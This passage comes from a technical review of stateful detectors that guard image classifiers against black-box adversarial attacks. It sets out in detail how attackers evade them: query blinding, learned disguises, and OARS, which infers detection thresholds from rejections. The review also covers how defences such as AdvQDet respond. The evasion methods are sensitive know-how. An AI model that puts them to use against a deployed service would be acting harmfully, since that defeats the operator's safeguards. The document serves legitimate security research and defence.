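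The attacks differ because only some of them take longer steps with a larger budget. NES adds noise of the same small size to the current picture, however far that picture is from the source input, so its second query already resembles its first. ECO changes small parts of the picture at a time and leaves most windows unchanged. The starting picture doesn't explain the difference, since label-only NES starts from the same kind of picture as the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump.

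The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump scale their steps to the remaining distance from the original image, and they stop once the perturbation is within the budget. With a small budget, they have to continue until their steps are short enough for Blacklight to detect, but a large budget can let them finish before then.

HopSkipJump may finish during its first binary search. Suppose again that the starting picture differs from the source input by 64 levels per value, so the midpoint between them is 32 levels from the source input. That is too far for a budget of 0.1, which allows 25.5 levels, but within a budget of 0.15, which allows 38. If the classifier gives the midpoint the target label, the attack has succeeded at the larger budget with queries so far apart that they share almost no hashes. This would explain why the stricter limit didn't improve detection of HopSkipJump at 0.2. The Boundary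 Attack covers the same distance in many smaller steps, and the stricter limit caught nearly all of those attacks.

With a limit of 15 and a budget of 0.2, Blacklight detected 40% of HopSkipJump attacks on MNIST, 50% on GTSRB and 85% on ImageNet. It detected every ECO attack on all four datasets.

These perturbation budgets are of little use to an attacker who needs an inconspicuous image. At a budget of 0.2, each pixel value can change by about 51 levels out of 255, and Li and colleagues point out that some benign images differ from each other by less than that.

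### Attacks with very few queries

An attack that needed only a handful of queries could also take larger steps, and would give the detector fewer chances to find a match. Since no such attack existed, Li and colleagues imitated one by keeping only a few evenly spaced queries from the records of ordinary attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight still detected 89% of Boundary Attacks and all of the others. With ten left, the results diverged:

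| Attack | Detected with ten queries left |
|---|---|
| ECO | 100% |
| NES with scores | 95% |
| HopSkipJump | 91% |
| Boundary Attack | 48% |
| NES with labels only | 31% |

Li and colleagues attribute the two low figures to how far these attacks move between the starting picture and the source input. Ten queries taken from thousands are likely to come from very different stages of the attack. Label-only NES averaged about 67,000 queries on CIFAR-10, so the ten that remain are thousands of queries apart. Keeping only ten also removes the batches of noisy copies that normally reveal the attack.

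A thinned record isn't a working attack, however, because the program needed the discarded queries to choose the later ones. A real ten-query attack would have to extract much more information from each answer, and its queries might be further apart than any of these.

In a second simulation, Li and colleagues assumed the attacker learns the exact gradient from every answer. They ran two white-box methods and counted each step as one query. The Carlini-Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, took an average of 6.3 queries, and Blacklight detected every attack. Projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and clips the picture to keep the change within the budget, took an average of 3.1 queries, and Blacklight detected 81% of attacks.

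An attacker with exact gradients could do better than this by taking a single large step. The fast gradient sign method does so by changing every value by the full budget at once. Chen, Carlini and Wagner used it with a substitute model, and at a budget of 0.05 it succeeded 73.8% of the time even though the gradients didn't come from the target model. A step of that size leaves an average of only 0.14 shared hashes, so Blacklight would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who sees only the target model's answers has to estimate the gradient first.

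### What larger steps cost the attacker

Hooda and colleagues estimated gradients with different amounts of noise, followed them, and recorded how much the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, increased. Stronger noise lowered the detection rate at any given false positive rate, but following the resulting gradient also raised the loss less.

They support this with a further theorem, but it is false as printed. According to the theorem, when β is small, the combined length of the slopes that the attacker measures along k noise patterns is almost certainly close to the length of the true gradient. But with 50 patterns and β = 0.001, the combined length is only about 0.007 times the gradient's. The evidence for a loss of accuracy therefore comes from the measurements.

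Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested label-only NES with a wider sampling radius, and the success rates show the size of the loss more clearly. The radius, μ, is the largest random change the attack makes to the copies it sends to approximate each score.

| Sampling radius μ | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| 0.064 | 15% | 453,651 | 8,895 |

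The second row gives averages for the successful attacks only. Both rows have one detection for every 51 queries, the maximum for Stateful Detection. The wider radius therefore made the attack slower and much less reliable without lowering its detection rate. The pixel detector also made 8,895 detections at the wider radius. To get past its threshold of 5.069, the attacker would have to raise μ to about 0.11, more than twice the perturbation budget.

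An attacker can also avoid filling the store with similar pictures by sending fewer copies for each score. With two copies instead of 50 and the wider radius, the average fell to 15,695 queries and 308 detections, but only 1% of attacks succeeded.

Li and colleagues tried to spread out the queries by raising the learning rate, which normally sets how far the picture moves after each gradient estimate. When they raised it more than a thousandfold for NES, the attack success rate fell to zero. For HopSkipJump, they raised it up to a millionfold, and the success rate fell to 15%. Blacklight still detected every attack. A higher learning rate moves successive batches of noisy copies further apart but leaves the copies within each batch as close as before, which would explain why the attacks didn't evade detection.

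Raising the noise within each batch would do more to evade Blacklight. Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that label-only NES still succeeded reasonably often with σ = 0.01, ten times the usual setting. Two such noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image should share only about 15 of Blacklight's 50 hashes, below the usual limit of 25. Blacklight would still detect the label-only attack from the extra copies sent to approximate each score, but an attacker who can see the scores doesn't need those copies.

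## Disguising queries with image transformations

An attacker who spreads queries out with random noise soon makes the model's answers useless. Brightening a picture or rotating it slightly can also move queries apart, and a classifier normally tolerates such changes. A brightened picture of a frog still shows a frog, so the attacker may still learn something about the original picture from its label.

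### Blinding and revealing

Chen, Carlini and Wagner call this strategy query blinding, after the blind signatures of cryptography, which let someone sign a document without seeing its contents. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier's answer for a picture x. A blinding function b uses random numbers r to make one or more disguised pictures, each at least a set distance from x:

b(x; r) = {x′₀, x′₁, …, x′ₙ}

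The attacker submits only these pictures, then estimates the answer for x with a revealing function g:

f(x) ≈ g(f(x′₀), f(x′₁), …, f(x′ₙ))

In most of the tests, the attacker disguises a picture x by submitting a single altered version of it, and the revealing function returns the altered version's label unchanged. The attacker assumes that x would get the same label.

A stronger disguise is more likely to change the classifier's label. Attacks make many of their queries near the decision boundary, where even a modest alteration can change the label by itself. A weak disguise preserves the label but leaves the query close to earlier ones. The attacker therefore needs a transformation that preserves the label but makes the query different enough from earlier ones to avoid detection.

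Classifiers tolerate some kinds of image change better than others. Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran label-only NES against their detector, but approximated each score with two transformed copies of the image instead of 50 noisy ones. They used the eight transformations that the detector's encoder was trained on, at the same strength, with an average ℓ2 change of 2.32.

| Disguise | Attack success rate | Average detections |
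|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 55% | 264 |
| Scaling of pixel values | 27% | 246 |
| Contrast | 23% | 219 |
| Rotation | 7% | 198 |
| Crop and resize | 7% | 119 |
| Shift | 4% | 131 |
| Uniform noise | 1% | 308 |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | – |

Brightness changes left the answers far more useful than noise of the same size did. More copies per score also helped. With 50 copies, the success rate for scaling rose to 83%, but the average number of detections rose to 6,614.

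None of these disguises hid the attack. The encoder made one detection for every 51 queries, the most it can make, and so did the pixel detector, since 2.32 is well below its threshold of 5.069.

### Stronger versions of familiar changes

Chen, Carlini and Wagner then strengthened the three most successful disguises until the average ℓ2 change was 5.10, just above the pixel threshold. Brightness varied by up to 0.204 in either direction, compared with 0.09 in the encoder's training. The contrast range they list is probably a misprint, because it is narrower than the one used in training. The table also includes a disguise produced by a neural network. Percentages are shares of the maximum possible number of detections, which is one per 51 queries.

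| Disguise | Attack success rate | Average queries | Encoder detections | Pixel detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 43% | 24,500 | 481 (100%) | 60 (12%) |
| Scaling of pixel values | 42% | 25,700 | 504 (100%) | 88 (17%) |
| Contrast | 37% | 19,100 | 375 (100%) | 85 (23%) |
| Auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 (37%) | 12 (5%) |

The counts are averages over successful attacks. An attacker would also lose accounts to the failed ones, which could run to 200,000 queries.

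The encoder made nearly every possible detection against the first three disguises. It had learned to ignore small changes in brightness, and it also ignored changes more than twice as large. The pixel detector missed most possible detections.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pixel detector, because the attacker filtered queries by pixel distance. An attacker can check each disguised picture against earlier queries and draw another if it is too close. This helps with brightness changes, which vary only one number, so disguises soon repeat. If a store held 500 copies of one picture with brightness spread evenly over the range, the 50 nearest to a query in the middle of the range would be only about 0.57 away on average, a ninth of the pixel threshold.

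A better method than drawing one picture at a time is to prepare many candidates in advance, link every pair closer than the threshold, and search for a large set with no links between its members. Simple approximations of this search found sets about twice as large. Filtering also reduced the encoder's detections, but under brightness changes the encoder still produced detections at its maximum rate.

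### A disguise learned by a neural network

An auto-encoder is a network that normally learns to reproduce its input. Chen, Carlini and Wagner instead trained one to produce varied pictures that the classifier would treat alike, by minimising this loss:

loss = H(f(α(x; r)), f(x)) − c · min(‖α(x; r₁) − α(x; r₂)‖², d²)

Here α(x; r) is the disguised picture. The cross-entropy, H, is low when the classifier gives similar scores to the disguised picture and the original. The other term rewards distance between two disguises of the same picture, but only up to d. They set c to 1, tried values of d from 2 to 20, and chose 10 because larger distances changed the classification too much. They used a separate classifier, trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, because a real attacker couldn't train on the target classifier.

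This was the most effective attack they found. The encoder made 37% of its possible detections but flagged only about 1.1% of the queries it tested, because the system keeps testing new queries until it detects one. There was about one detection per 138 queries, and the first 50 of each 138 went untested while the store filled, which leaves one detection in about 88 tests. Under strong brightness changes, the encoder flagged nearly every query it tested.

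The encoder therefore tolerated stronger versions of the changes it was trained on, but only weakly tolerated a new kind of change. The size of the changes may also have contributed, since the auto-encoder's target distance between disguises was 10, while two randomly brightened copies are typically about 7.5 apart. The auto-encoder's training involved the similarity encoder only in the choice of d. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest that an attacker could do better by training the auto-encoder to fool substitute encoders, and that a defender could train the auto-encoder and similarity encoder against each other.

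An encoder that ignored everything the classifier ignores would give all pictures of frogs similar encodings, so honest users who sent many of them would set off false alarms.

Disguises helped the Boundary Attack less. With brightness changes, its success rate fell from 100% to 2%. The attack sets its step length from the labels of recent queries, and the disguise distorted those labels enough to shrink the steps and stall the attack. With the auto-encoder disguise, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, and the detector made only 36% of its possible detections. But the attack needed 34,200 queries instead of 14,700, so average detections fell only from 288 to 240.

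### Blacklight and transformed queries

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to every query or by randomly shifting, rotating or zooming it. They ran each attack 20 times per setting. The table shows how often the disguised attacks would have succeeded without a defence.

| Change to each query | NES with scores | NES with labels only | Boundary Attack | ECO | HopSkipJump |
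|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 0.0001 | 85% | 25% | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Noise, 0.001 | 60% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Noise, 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 5% |
| Noise, 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shift, up to 10% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotation, up to 10° | 75% | 45% | 90% | 0% | 5% |
| Zoom, up to 10% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| All three | 60% | 20% | 90% | 0% | 15% |

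Blacklight detected every attack that would have succeeded. In some settings that means a single attack, since 5% of 20 is one.

Detecting an attack once isn't enough to block it, because an operator who only rejects matching queries still answers the others. Li and colleagues don't report what share of the disguised attacks' queries Blacklight detects, or how often those attacks succeed when Blacklight rejects matching queries.

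The stored queries probably covered most of the possible shifts. A shift of up to 10% moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most three whole pixels in each direction, which allows 49 positions, so any 50 queries must include two with the same shift. Once the store holds a query at every position, almost every further query should match an earlier one if the underlying picture has hardly changed. This holds even for the version with secret offsets, which shouldn't recognise a copy shifted to a new position. Rotation and zoom also vary only one number each, but in finer steps.

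Feng and colleagues tested similar disguises with the detectors active. They randomly rotated, shifted and zoomed every query, and ended an attack at its first rejection. Against Blacklight and PIHA, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of celebrity portraits, five of the six attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. The sixth, Square Attack, succeeded up to 35% of the time. Its successful runs took two queries on average, so the detector had almost nothing to compare them with.

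Disguising the queries sometimes made an attack less successful. On the portraits, NES succeeded against PIHA 39% of the time without a disguise but never with one. When Feng and colleagues inspected failed attacks, they found that the transformations could get queries past the detector but made the answers too imprecise to guide the search.

These success rates show that disguised attacks rarely finish without a match. But they don't measure how well an attacker would do by continuing after a rejection, which Blacklight allows by leaving accounts open.

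### An attacker who knows every setting but the salt

Li and colleagues also tested a disguise designed to evade Blacklight. In the 2022 version of the test, the attacker knows the bin width, window length and window spacing, but not the salt (the secret values in the hashes and the offsets). For each query, the attacker changes at least one value in every window by 50 levels, enough to cross a bin edge whatever the offset, and never repeats a pattern of changes.

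These queries evaded Blacklight, but the Boundary Attack, ECO and HopSkipJump still had a 0% success rate on all four datasets after 100,000 queries. The transformations changed the images so much that the model's answers no longer showed where the decision boundary lay for the original image.

The disguise also has to change the image more as the attack goes on. With windows of 20 values, the attacker can change one value in 20 in only 40 ways, by choosing one of 20 positions and moving the value up or down. On a CIFAR-10 image, each such pattern has an ℓ2 size of about 2.4. Changing two values in 20 allows 760 more patterns, and changing three allows 9,120. By the 10,000th query, the attacker has used all of these and has to change four values in 20, which raises the ℓ2 size to about 4.9.

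But this attacker alters more windows than necessary, since changing about half is usually enough to avoid a match. A lighter disguise might have left the answers informative enough for the attack to progress. In their 2020 preprint, the researchers did consider an attacker who allowed that much overlap, but they judged the attack by how soon the changes exceeded the perturbation budget.

The test also shows how much Blacklight depends on its secret offsets. Without them, attackers who worked out the bin edges by probing the detector succeeded up to 25% of the time on CIFAR-10. They needed only tiny changes because, in a window of 20 values, the one closest to an edge is on average about 1.2 levels away. With the offsets on and the other settings unknown, attackers who changed 5, 10 or 15 values in every 20 never succeeded, and Blacklight still flagged 78% of the queries.

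### Why the failures don't establish security

The simple transformations failed partly because they have so few parameters that the disguises soon resemble each other. The attacker also fixed the transformations' strength in advance and trusted every answer, so errors caused by the disguise affected the search. An attacker can instead use transformations with more parameters, adjust their strength during the attack, and allow for errors in the answers.

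Chen, Carlini and Wagner give a counterexample to their own detector for a service that returns scores. The attacker picks a random direction u and submits two pictures along it, one at a distance d from x and the other slightly further away, at d + h. If the scores are y₀ and y₁, the revealing function is:

f(x) ≈ y₀ + (d/h)(y₀ − y₁)

This extends the line through the two scores back to x, which works because a classifier's scores often change almost linearly over short distances. With d = 4 and h = 0.2, scores of 0.50 and 0.49 give an estimate of 0.50 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.70. Averaging over several directions makes the estimate more accurate.

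Pictures in different random directions are about 5.7 apart (1.41 × 4), which is beyond the pixel detector's threshold. Each picture has one very close partner, but this barely changes an average over 50 neighbours. Chen, Carlini and Wagner report that score-based NES succeeded against their detector with this kind of disguise, though they give no success rate.

Blacklight compares each query with its closest match, so it should catch the second picture of each pair. At h = 0.2, the two pictures should share about 37 of their 50 hashes. A wider gap would avoid the match but make the straight-line estimate less reliable. Rounding the scores would also hinder the attacker, because the formula magnifies small errors. With d = 4 and h = 0.2, rounding to two decimal places could shift the estimate by up to 0.2.

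Blacklight rejects queries that are too similar, so an attacker can use the rejections to work out how far apart queries need to be, or how strong any other disguise needs to be. Feng and colleagues used them to adjust the distance between queries during the attack.

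## Attacks that learn from the detector's rejections

Each time a detector answers or rejects a query, the sender learns whether the query fell within the threshold distance of anything in the store. Feng and colleagues used this leak to build an attack strategy that defeated Blacklight and PIHA, which had stopped nearly all earlier attacks.

### What a rejection reveals

Blacklight's secret values prevent attackers from calculating fingerprints, but attackers can still learn whether a query matched an earlier one. To avoid further matches, they only need to know how far apart queries must be for the detector to usually accept them.

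This spacing is a single number, so it is much easier to find than a secret key. If the detector rejects queries at one spacing and accepts them at a wider one, a test halfway between rules out half of the remaining range, so ten tests narrow the range about a thousandfold. Each test takes several queries, because two copies with the same amount of random noise don't always share the same number of hashes. The search also relies on rejections becoming steadily rarer as queries move further apart, which is roughly true of any detector that compares a distance with a threshold.

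Feng and colleagues call their strategy Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling, or OARS. The "oracle" is the detector, whose acceptance or rejection of each query serves as a yes-or-no answer. Rejection sampling is a statistical method that draws candidates at random and discards those that fail a test. OARS uses it both to adjust the spacing of the queries until the detector accepts most of them and to replace any query the detector still rejects with another random one. Query blinding, by contrast, fixes the strength of the disguise in advance.

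The wider spacing makes the underlying attack less precise. Gradient estimates are rougher, steps can't become arbitrarily short, and a binary search for the decision boundary has to stop before its queries get too close together.

An operator would see a mixture of accepted and rejected queries at first, then a long series with few rejections. Li, Zhang and colleagues recorded one such attack on an ImageNet picture, in which NES with OARS got past Blacklight after 3,075 queries. Blacklight accepted 97.4% of them and rejected only about 80. It normally flags about 98% of queries from unmodified NES.

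### Results against Blacklight and PIHA

Feng and colleagues added OARS to NES, Square Attack, HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and the Boundary Attack. They tested these against four detectors (Blacklight, PIHA, Stateful Detection and one for malware), using 100 inputs for each combination of attack, detector and dataset, and a limit of 100,000 queries per attack. The perturbation budget for images was 0.05. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had to produce a randomly chosen label, while the other three could produce any wrong label. The detectors stayed on even while the attack was searching for a spacing.

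The table shows success rates against Blacklight, which stopped every unmodified attack. Feng and colleagues also tested OARS with redrawing but without adapting the spacing, to separate the effects of its two parts.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, redrawing only | CIFAR-10, full OARS | ImageNet, redrawing only | ImageNet, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Square Attack | 0% | 93% | 0% | 84% |
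| HopSkipJump | 0% | 82% | 0% | 50% |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% | 0% | 50% |
| SurFree | 79% | 81% | 71% | 93% |
| Boundary Attack | 7% | 98% | 28% | 38% |

Against PIHA, full OARS succeeded 67% to 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 46% to 100% on ImageNet. On celebrity portraits, every attack succeeded at least 70% of the time against both detectors. For every pairing of detector and dataset, at least one attack reached 99%.

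The unmodified attacks in this comparison stopped at their first rejection, which could exaggerate the benefit of OARS. But Li and colleagues had already let attacks on Blacklight continue to the query limit, and those also failed every time. The CIFAR-10 figures for Blacklight are fairly precise. When Feng and colleagues repeated these tests with 1,000 images, success rates ranged from 83% for SurFree to 99% for the Boundary Attack, all within four percentage points of the first results.

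The lower success rates on ImageNet have different causes for different attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that QEBA succeeded only 53% of the time without a detector, so OARS restored nearly all of its usual effectiveness. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack always succeeded without a detector, so their failures with OARS were due to Blacklight, which stopped half of the HopSkipJump attacks and 62% of the Boundary Attacks.

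### Redrawing and adapting

Redrawing alone did not help NES, HopSkipJump or QEBA against Blacklight on any of the three image datasets. These attacks send batches of copies with weak noise, and a redrawn copy is as close to the others as the one it replaces, so Blacklight rejects it too. Such a batch gets past Blacklight only if the noise is stronger.

SurFree tries different random directions from the current image, so a redrawn query can be far from the rejected one. With redrawing alone, it succeeded against Blacklight 71% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset. Adapting the spacing as well added only two percentage points on CIFAR-10 but tripled the average number of queries, from 48 to 145. Against PIHA on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 67% with both and 74% with redrawing alone, though a difference of seven images could be chance.

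Redrawing never helped Square Attack against Blacklight, because a single patch leaves most windows unchanged wherever it is placed. With the full strategy, the attack changes several patches at once. Against PIHA, redrawing alone raised Square Attack's success rate from 29% to 90% on CIFAR-10 but only from 28% to 34% on ImageNet.

### Repeat tests

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with the same six attacks and similar settings. Against Blacklight, OARS succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 37% to 93% on ImageNet. HopSkipJump's success rate on ImageNet was 93%, compared with 50% in the original study. Against PIHA, OARS succeeded 39% to 100% of the time across the two datasets.

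The OARS results also show that early detection achieves little if the operator only rejects the matching query. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight first flagged HopSkipJump after an average of about seven queries, both with and without OARS, yet every attack using OARS succeeded. The attack detection rate was high, but the detector no longer flagged enough of the later queries to stop the attacks.

Wang and colleagues also ran Stateful Detection with one store for all users, so that attackers couldn't evade it by spreading queries across accounts. On CIFAR-10, OARS's success rate still ranged from 53% with NES to 100% with four of the six attacks. The detector can't flag anything before the 51st query, but most of the attacks needed several hundred queries even without a defence, so this delay can't be the main reason it failed.

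*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tested attacks with OARS against Blacklight. On 20 ImageNet pictures, HopSkipJump succeeded 35% of the time and the Boundary Attack 55%. On 20 CIFAR-10 pictures, neither succeeded, although the other two studies found success rates of 82% to 100%. This study allowed 50,000 queries instead of 100,000, but its attacks also seem to have run differently. Without a defence, they needed at least 20,000 queries, whereas HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 needed only about 265 in Wang and colleagues' tests. The 0% may therefore reflect slower settings or a stricter definition of success. A test on only 20 pictures is also weak evidence against the larger studies.

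*Query Provenance Analysis*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, lists success rates identical to those of Feng and colleagues for all 36 combinations that both report, so it probably isn't an independent confirmation. It adds results for MNIST, where OARS with NES succeeded only 2% of the time against Blacklight. NES is weak on MNIST even without a detector, succeeding 40% of the time. The other five attacks succeeded 55% to 87% of the time.

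### The cost to the attacker

NES with OARS needed an average of 1,540 queries on CIFAR-10 against Blacklight, compared with about 900 against an undefended model. Feng and colleagues say commercial services charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the detector adds less than a dollar to the cost of an adversarial example. The largest increase they report is about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

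These averages include only successful attacks. With HopSkipJump on ImageNet, half of the attempts against Blacklight failed. If each failure used all 100,000 queries, an attacker would need about 127,600 queries per success, at a cost of up to $191. An attacker also has to choose search ranges for each new dataset, which took Feng and colleagues about 1,000 queries.

OARS saves the attacker far more in time. With it, an attacker using HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 needed an average of 1,615 queries and did not have to wait for Blacklight to clear its store after each rejection, which would have taken about three years in total.

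Feng and colleagues ran the ordinary attacks, without OARS, against the original Stateful Detection, which closes accounts, and opened a new account after each closure. On average, SurFree needed three accounts, Square Attack two, and HopSkipJump 21, the most of any attack. These totals include an extra account for checking whether the detector uses one store for all accounts. If a query that led to one account's closure also triggers a detection from another account, the accounts must share a store.

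These numbers are much lower than the 288 accounts the Boundary Attack needed in Chen, Carlini and Wagner's test, partly because their attack was targeted. The Boundary Attack here needed 14 accounts and could produce any wrong label.

### Stricter thresholds and other settings

An operator can respond to wider spacing by linking queries that are less alike. Feng and colleagues made Blacklight's threshold stricter, equivalent to lowering its limit from 25 shared hashes to 15. This raised the false positive rate on about a million TinyImages pictures from 0.2% to 0.9%. All six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time on CIFAR-10, because OARS found the new threshold and spaced its queries further apart.

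The stricter limit forces the attacker to increase the spacing only slightly, from a change of about 1.7 levels per value to about 2.9. The attack then has to work under slightly stronger noise, but the operator gets more than four times as many false alarms.

Changing Blacklight's bin width or window size didn't help either. Feng and colleagues tried bins of 20 and 100 levels instead of 50, and windows of 10 and 50 values instead of 20. Each time, they reset the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%. With each setting, every attack succeeded at least 80% of the time, and at least one reached 99%. Wider bins also make unrelated images share more hashes, so an operator has to require more matches to keep the same false positive rate.

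They also replaced Blacklight's hashes with pHash, a common perceptual hash, and PDQ, one Facebook developed to find copies of images. NES with OARS succeeded 99% of the time against pHash and 96% against PDQ. These hashes tolerate some editing, but the detector still compares them with a threshold and reveals the result.

### Combined detectors

An operator could run Blacklight and PIHA together and reject any query that either one flags. The two detectors respond to different changes, so one might flag a query that evades the other. Feng and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10.

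| Attack with OARS | Blacklight alone | PIHA alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 81% |
| Square Attack | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 76% | 67% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 90% | 89% |

The combination was hardly better than the stronger detector alone. HopSkipJump lost the most, but only nine percentage points compared with PIHA alone. The attacker sees the pair as one detector with a single answer, and a spacing wide enough to get past the stricter one will usually get past both. The operator also gets false alarms from both detectors.

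### Hiding the rejection

If rejections reveal the threshold, an operator could stop announcing them. Feng and colleagues considered returning random labels or noisy scores after a match but didn't test this. They expect an attacker to recognise such answers from their statistical pattern. Random labels can also give the attacker a wrong answer for an unaltered picture, since sending the same picture twice may return a random wrong label the second time.

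Wang and colleagues suggest returning the stored answer to an earlier query whenever a new query matches it, even if the two aren't identical. An honest user who sends a similar photograph would then usually get a correct label. Their detector combines this response with a new encoder, so its results don't show how much the response contributes.

A stored answer hides the match better when the service returns only labels than when it returns scores. Two slightly different pictures often have the same label, so a repeated label reveals little by itself. But they rarely have exactly the same scores, so an attacker who sees identical scores for two different pictures can infer a match. Rounding the scores would make identical scores more common and the inference less certain. Even with labels alone, an attacker whose picture is close to the decision boundary would expect noisy copies of it to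 get a mix of labels, and could become suspicious if they all got the same one.

An attacker may not need rejections. Blacklight's code and default settings are public, and its secret values barely affect how many hashes two noisy pictures share on average. Someone could run a private copy with different secrets and measure the necessary spacing between queries without querying the service. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes a modified Boundary Attack that evaded Blacklight with little probing, though it gives no success rate. Hiding rejections makes the right spacing harder to find, but an attacker who has found it can still use it.

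### The gap between linkable and informative spacing

OARS can work only if some spacing is both too wide for the detector to link the queries and narrow enough for the model's answers to guide the attack. Let s₁ be the spacing beyond which the detector accepts most queries, and s₂ the widest spacing at which the answers are still useful. The attack then needs:

s₁ < s₂

For Blacklight on CIFAR-10, s₁ is small. Two copies of a picture with added Gaussian noise should share fewer than 25 hashes on average once the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 0.006, and NES can still estimate useful gradients with noise of 0.01. Blacklight therefore leaves a range of noise that an attacker can use, at least when the service returns scores.

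Label-only NES became unreliable well before its queries were far enough apart to evade Chen, Carlini and Wagner's pixel detector. Score-based NES, however, got past the same kind of threshold by extrapolating from pairs of scores. Whether an attack can space its queries widely enough to evade detection and still work depends on both the detector and the attack, so an operator who has blocked one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

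Hooda and colleagues' measurements with random noise cover both sides of the gap, but they don't give a single value for s₂ because an attacker can partly make up for poor gradients by sending more queries. For example, NES with OARS needed about 70% more queries than usual on CIFAR-10.

A detector can close the gap by linking queries that are farther apart without flagging more benign ones. A stricter threshold alone doesn't achieve this, because it raises the false positive rate. The operator needs features that better separate altered copies from unrelated pictures, or additional evidence from a whole series of queries. Later detectors use both approaches. One of them uses coarser hash matching. OARS needed about twice as much noise against it as against Blacklight, and no attack on it succeeded.

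An operator can also make these attacks harder by making each answer less informative. In Feng and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with Blacklight, the targeted attack that used scores (NES) succeeded every time, while those that used only labels (HopSkipJump and QEBA) succeeded half the time. Withholding scores would therefore have stopped NES, but not SurFree, an untargeted attack that needs only labels and succeeded 93% of the time. Against PIHA, withholding scores would have made little difference, because the two targeted label-only attacks succeeded 91% and 96% of the time.

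## Detectors built to withstand adaptive attacks

Feng and colleagues showed that OARS could get past the earlier detectors by learning from which queries they rejected. Other researchers then designed detectors to withstand it. AdvQDet uses features trained to stay almost the same even when an attacker chooses the changes to the input. Other detectors look for patterns across a whole series of queries, which can remain visible when no two queries are close enough to match.

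### Training features against hostile changes

Wang and colleagues built AdvQDet on the image encoder of CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They tuned it on ImageNet by adding 20 adjustable inputs, called prompt tokens, which the encoder processes along with each picture.

Each training step draws 1,024 pictures and makes two altered views of each, using ordinary edits. A white-box attack then changes every value in each view by up to 8 levels out of 255. In this kind of training, the attack looks for changes that raise the loss, which here means driving the two views' encodings apart. For two views i and j of the same picture, the loss is:

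L(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/T) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/T) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two encodings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. T is a constant that sets how strongly the loss depends on the most similar pictures. The sum runs over the views in the batch, so the loss falls when i is closer to j than to views of other pictures. Training minimises an equal mixture of this loss for the edited views and for the attacked ones:

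total loss = 0.5 × L(edited pair) + 0.5 × L(attacked pair)

The second half distinguishes AdvQDet from Stateful Detection, whose encoder learned only from random alterations. Neither half compares an unattacked view with an attacked one, although a real attack often begins with the unaltered picture. The training attack is also weaker than the ones in the tests, with a limit of 8 levels (about 0.031) compared with 0.05. The detector can work only if its training carries over to these cases.

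AdvQDet turns each query into a vector of 512 numbers and compares it with the vectors of all earlier queries from all users. It registers a match if the cosine similarity to any of them exceeds 0.95 (an angle of about 18 degrees) for small images, or 0.90 (about 26 degrees) for larger ones. After a match, the service can repeat its stored answer to the most similar earlier query.

At half precision, each encoding takes up 1,024 bytes, so a service with ten million queries a day would need about 10 gigabytes to store each day's encodings. Comparing one query with a million stored ones took 2.6 milliseconds on a graphics card.

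Wang and colleagues tested AdvQDet against seven ordinary attacks on five image datasets. It detected 97% of the attacks within three queries and 99% within five, and none succeeded. Detection took 2.7 queries on average, compared with 27 for Blacklight and 51 for PIHA. Blacklight's average is high mostly because it took between 238 and 297 queries to detect the Boundary Attack on three datasets of larger images. Across the other 32 combinations of attack and dataset, it averaged about five.

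### AdvQDet against adaptive attacks

Wang and colleagues then added OARS to six attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AdvQDet first flagged them after 2.94 queries on average, and again none succeeded.

AdvQDet does better than Blacklight because it keeps flagging queries after the first detection. Early detection alone isn't enough, since Blacklight also flags some OARS attacks early but fails to stop them. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, ran Square Attack with OARS against AdvQDet, which flagged 99.57% of the 700 queries, all but the first three. OARS needs some accepted queries to learn from, and it used up those three while still looking for a suitable spacing.

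Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the detector works. One attacker has the CLIP encoder but not the tuned prompt tokens, and another has the complete detector. Both still have to query the classifier to see its answers. After each step of the ordinary attack, the attacker takes ten white-box steps against the encoder to make the next query look less like earlier ones.

Query similarity stayed high throughout the first 50 queries when the attacker had only CLIP. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector lowered it slightly, but using more prompt tokens raised it again. Attacks on the complete detector also took roughly 100 times as many queries to converge.

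This is weaker evidence than the OARS test. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as detected if any of its first five queries produced a match, and they did not report a success rate for attackers who continued. The white-box steps also search only for small changes to the picture, but an attacker can replace whole parts of it in the intermediate queries.

### False matches between similar pictures

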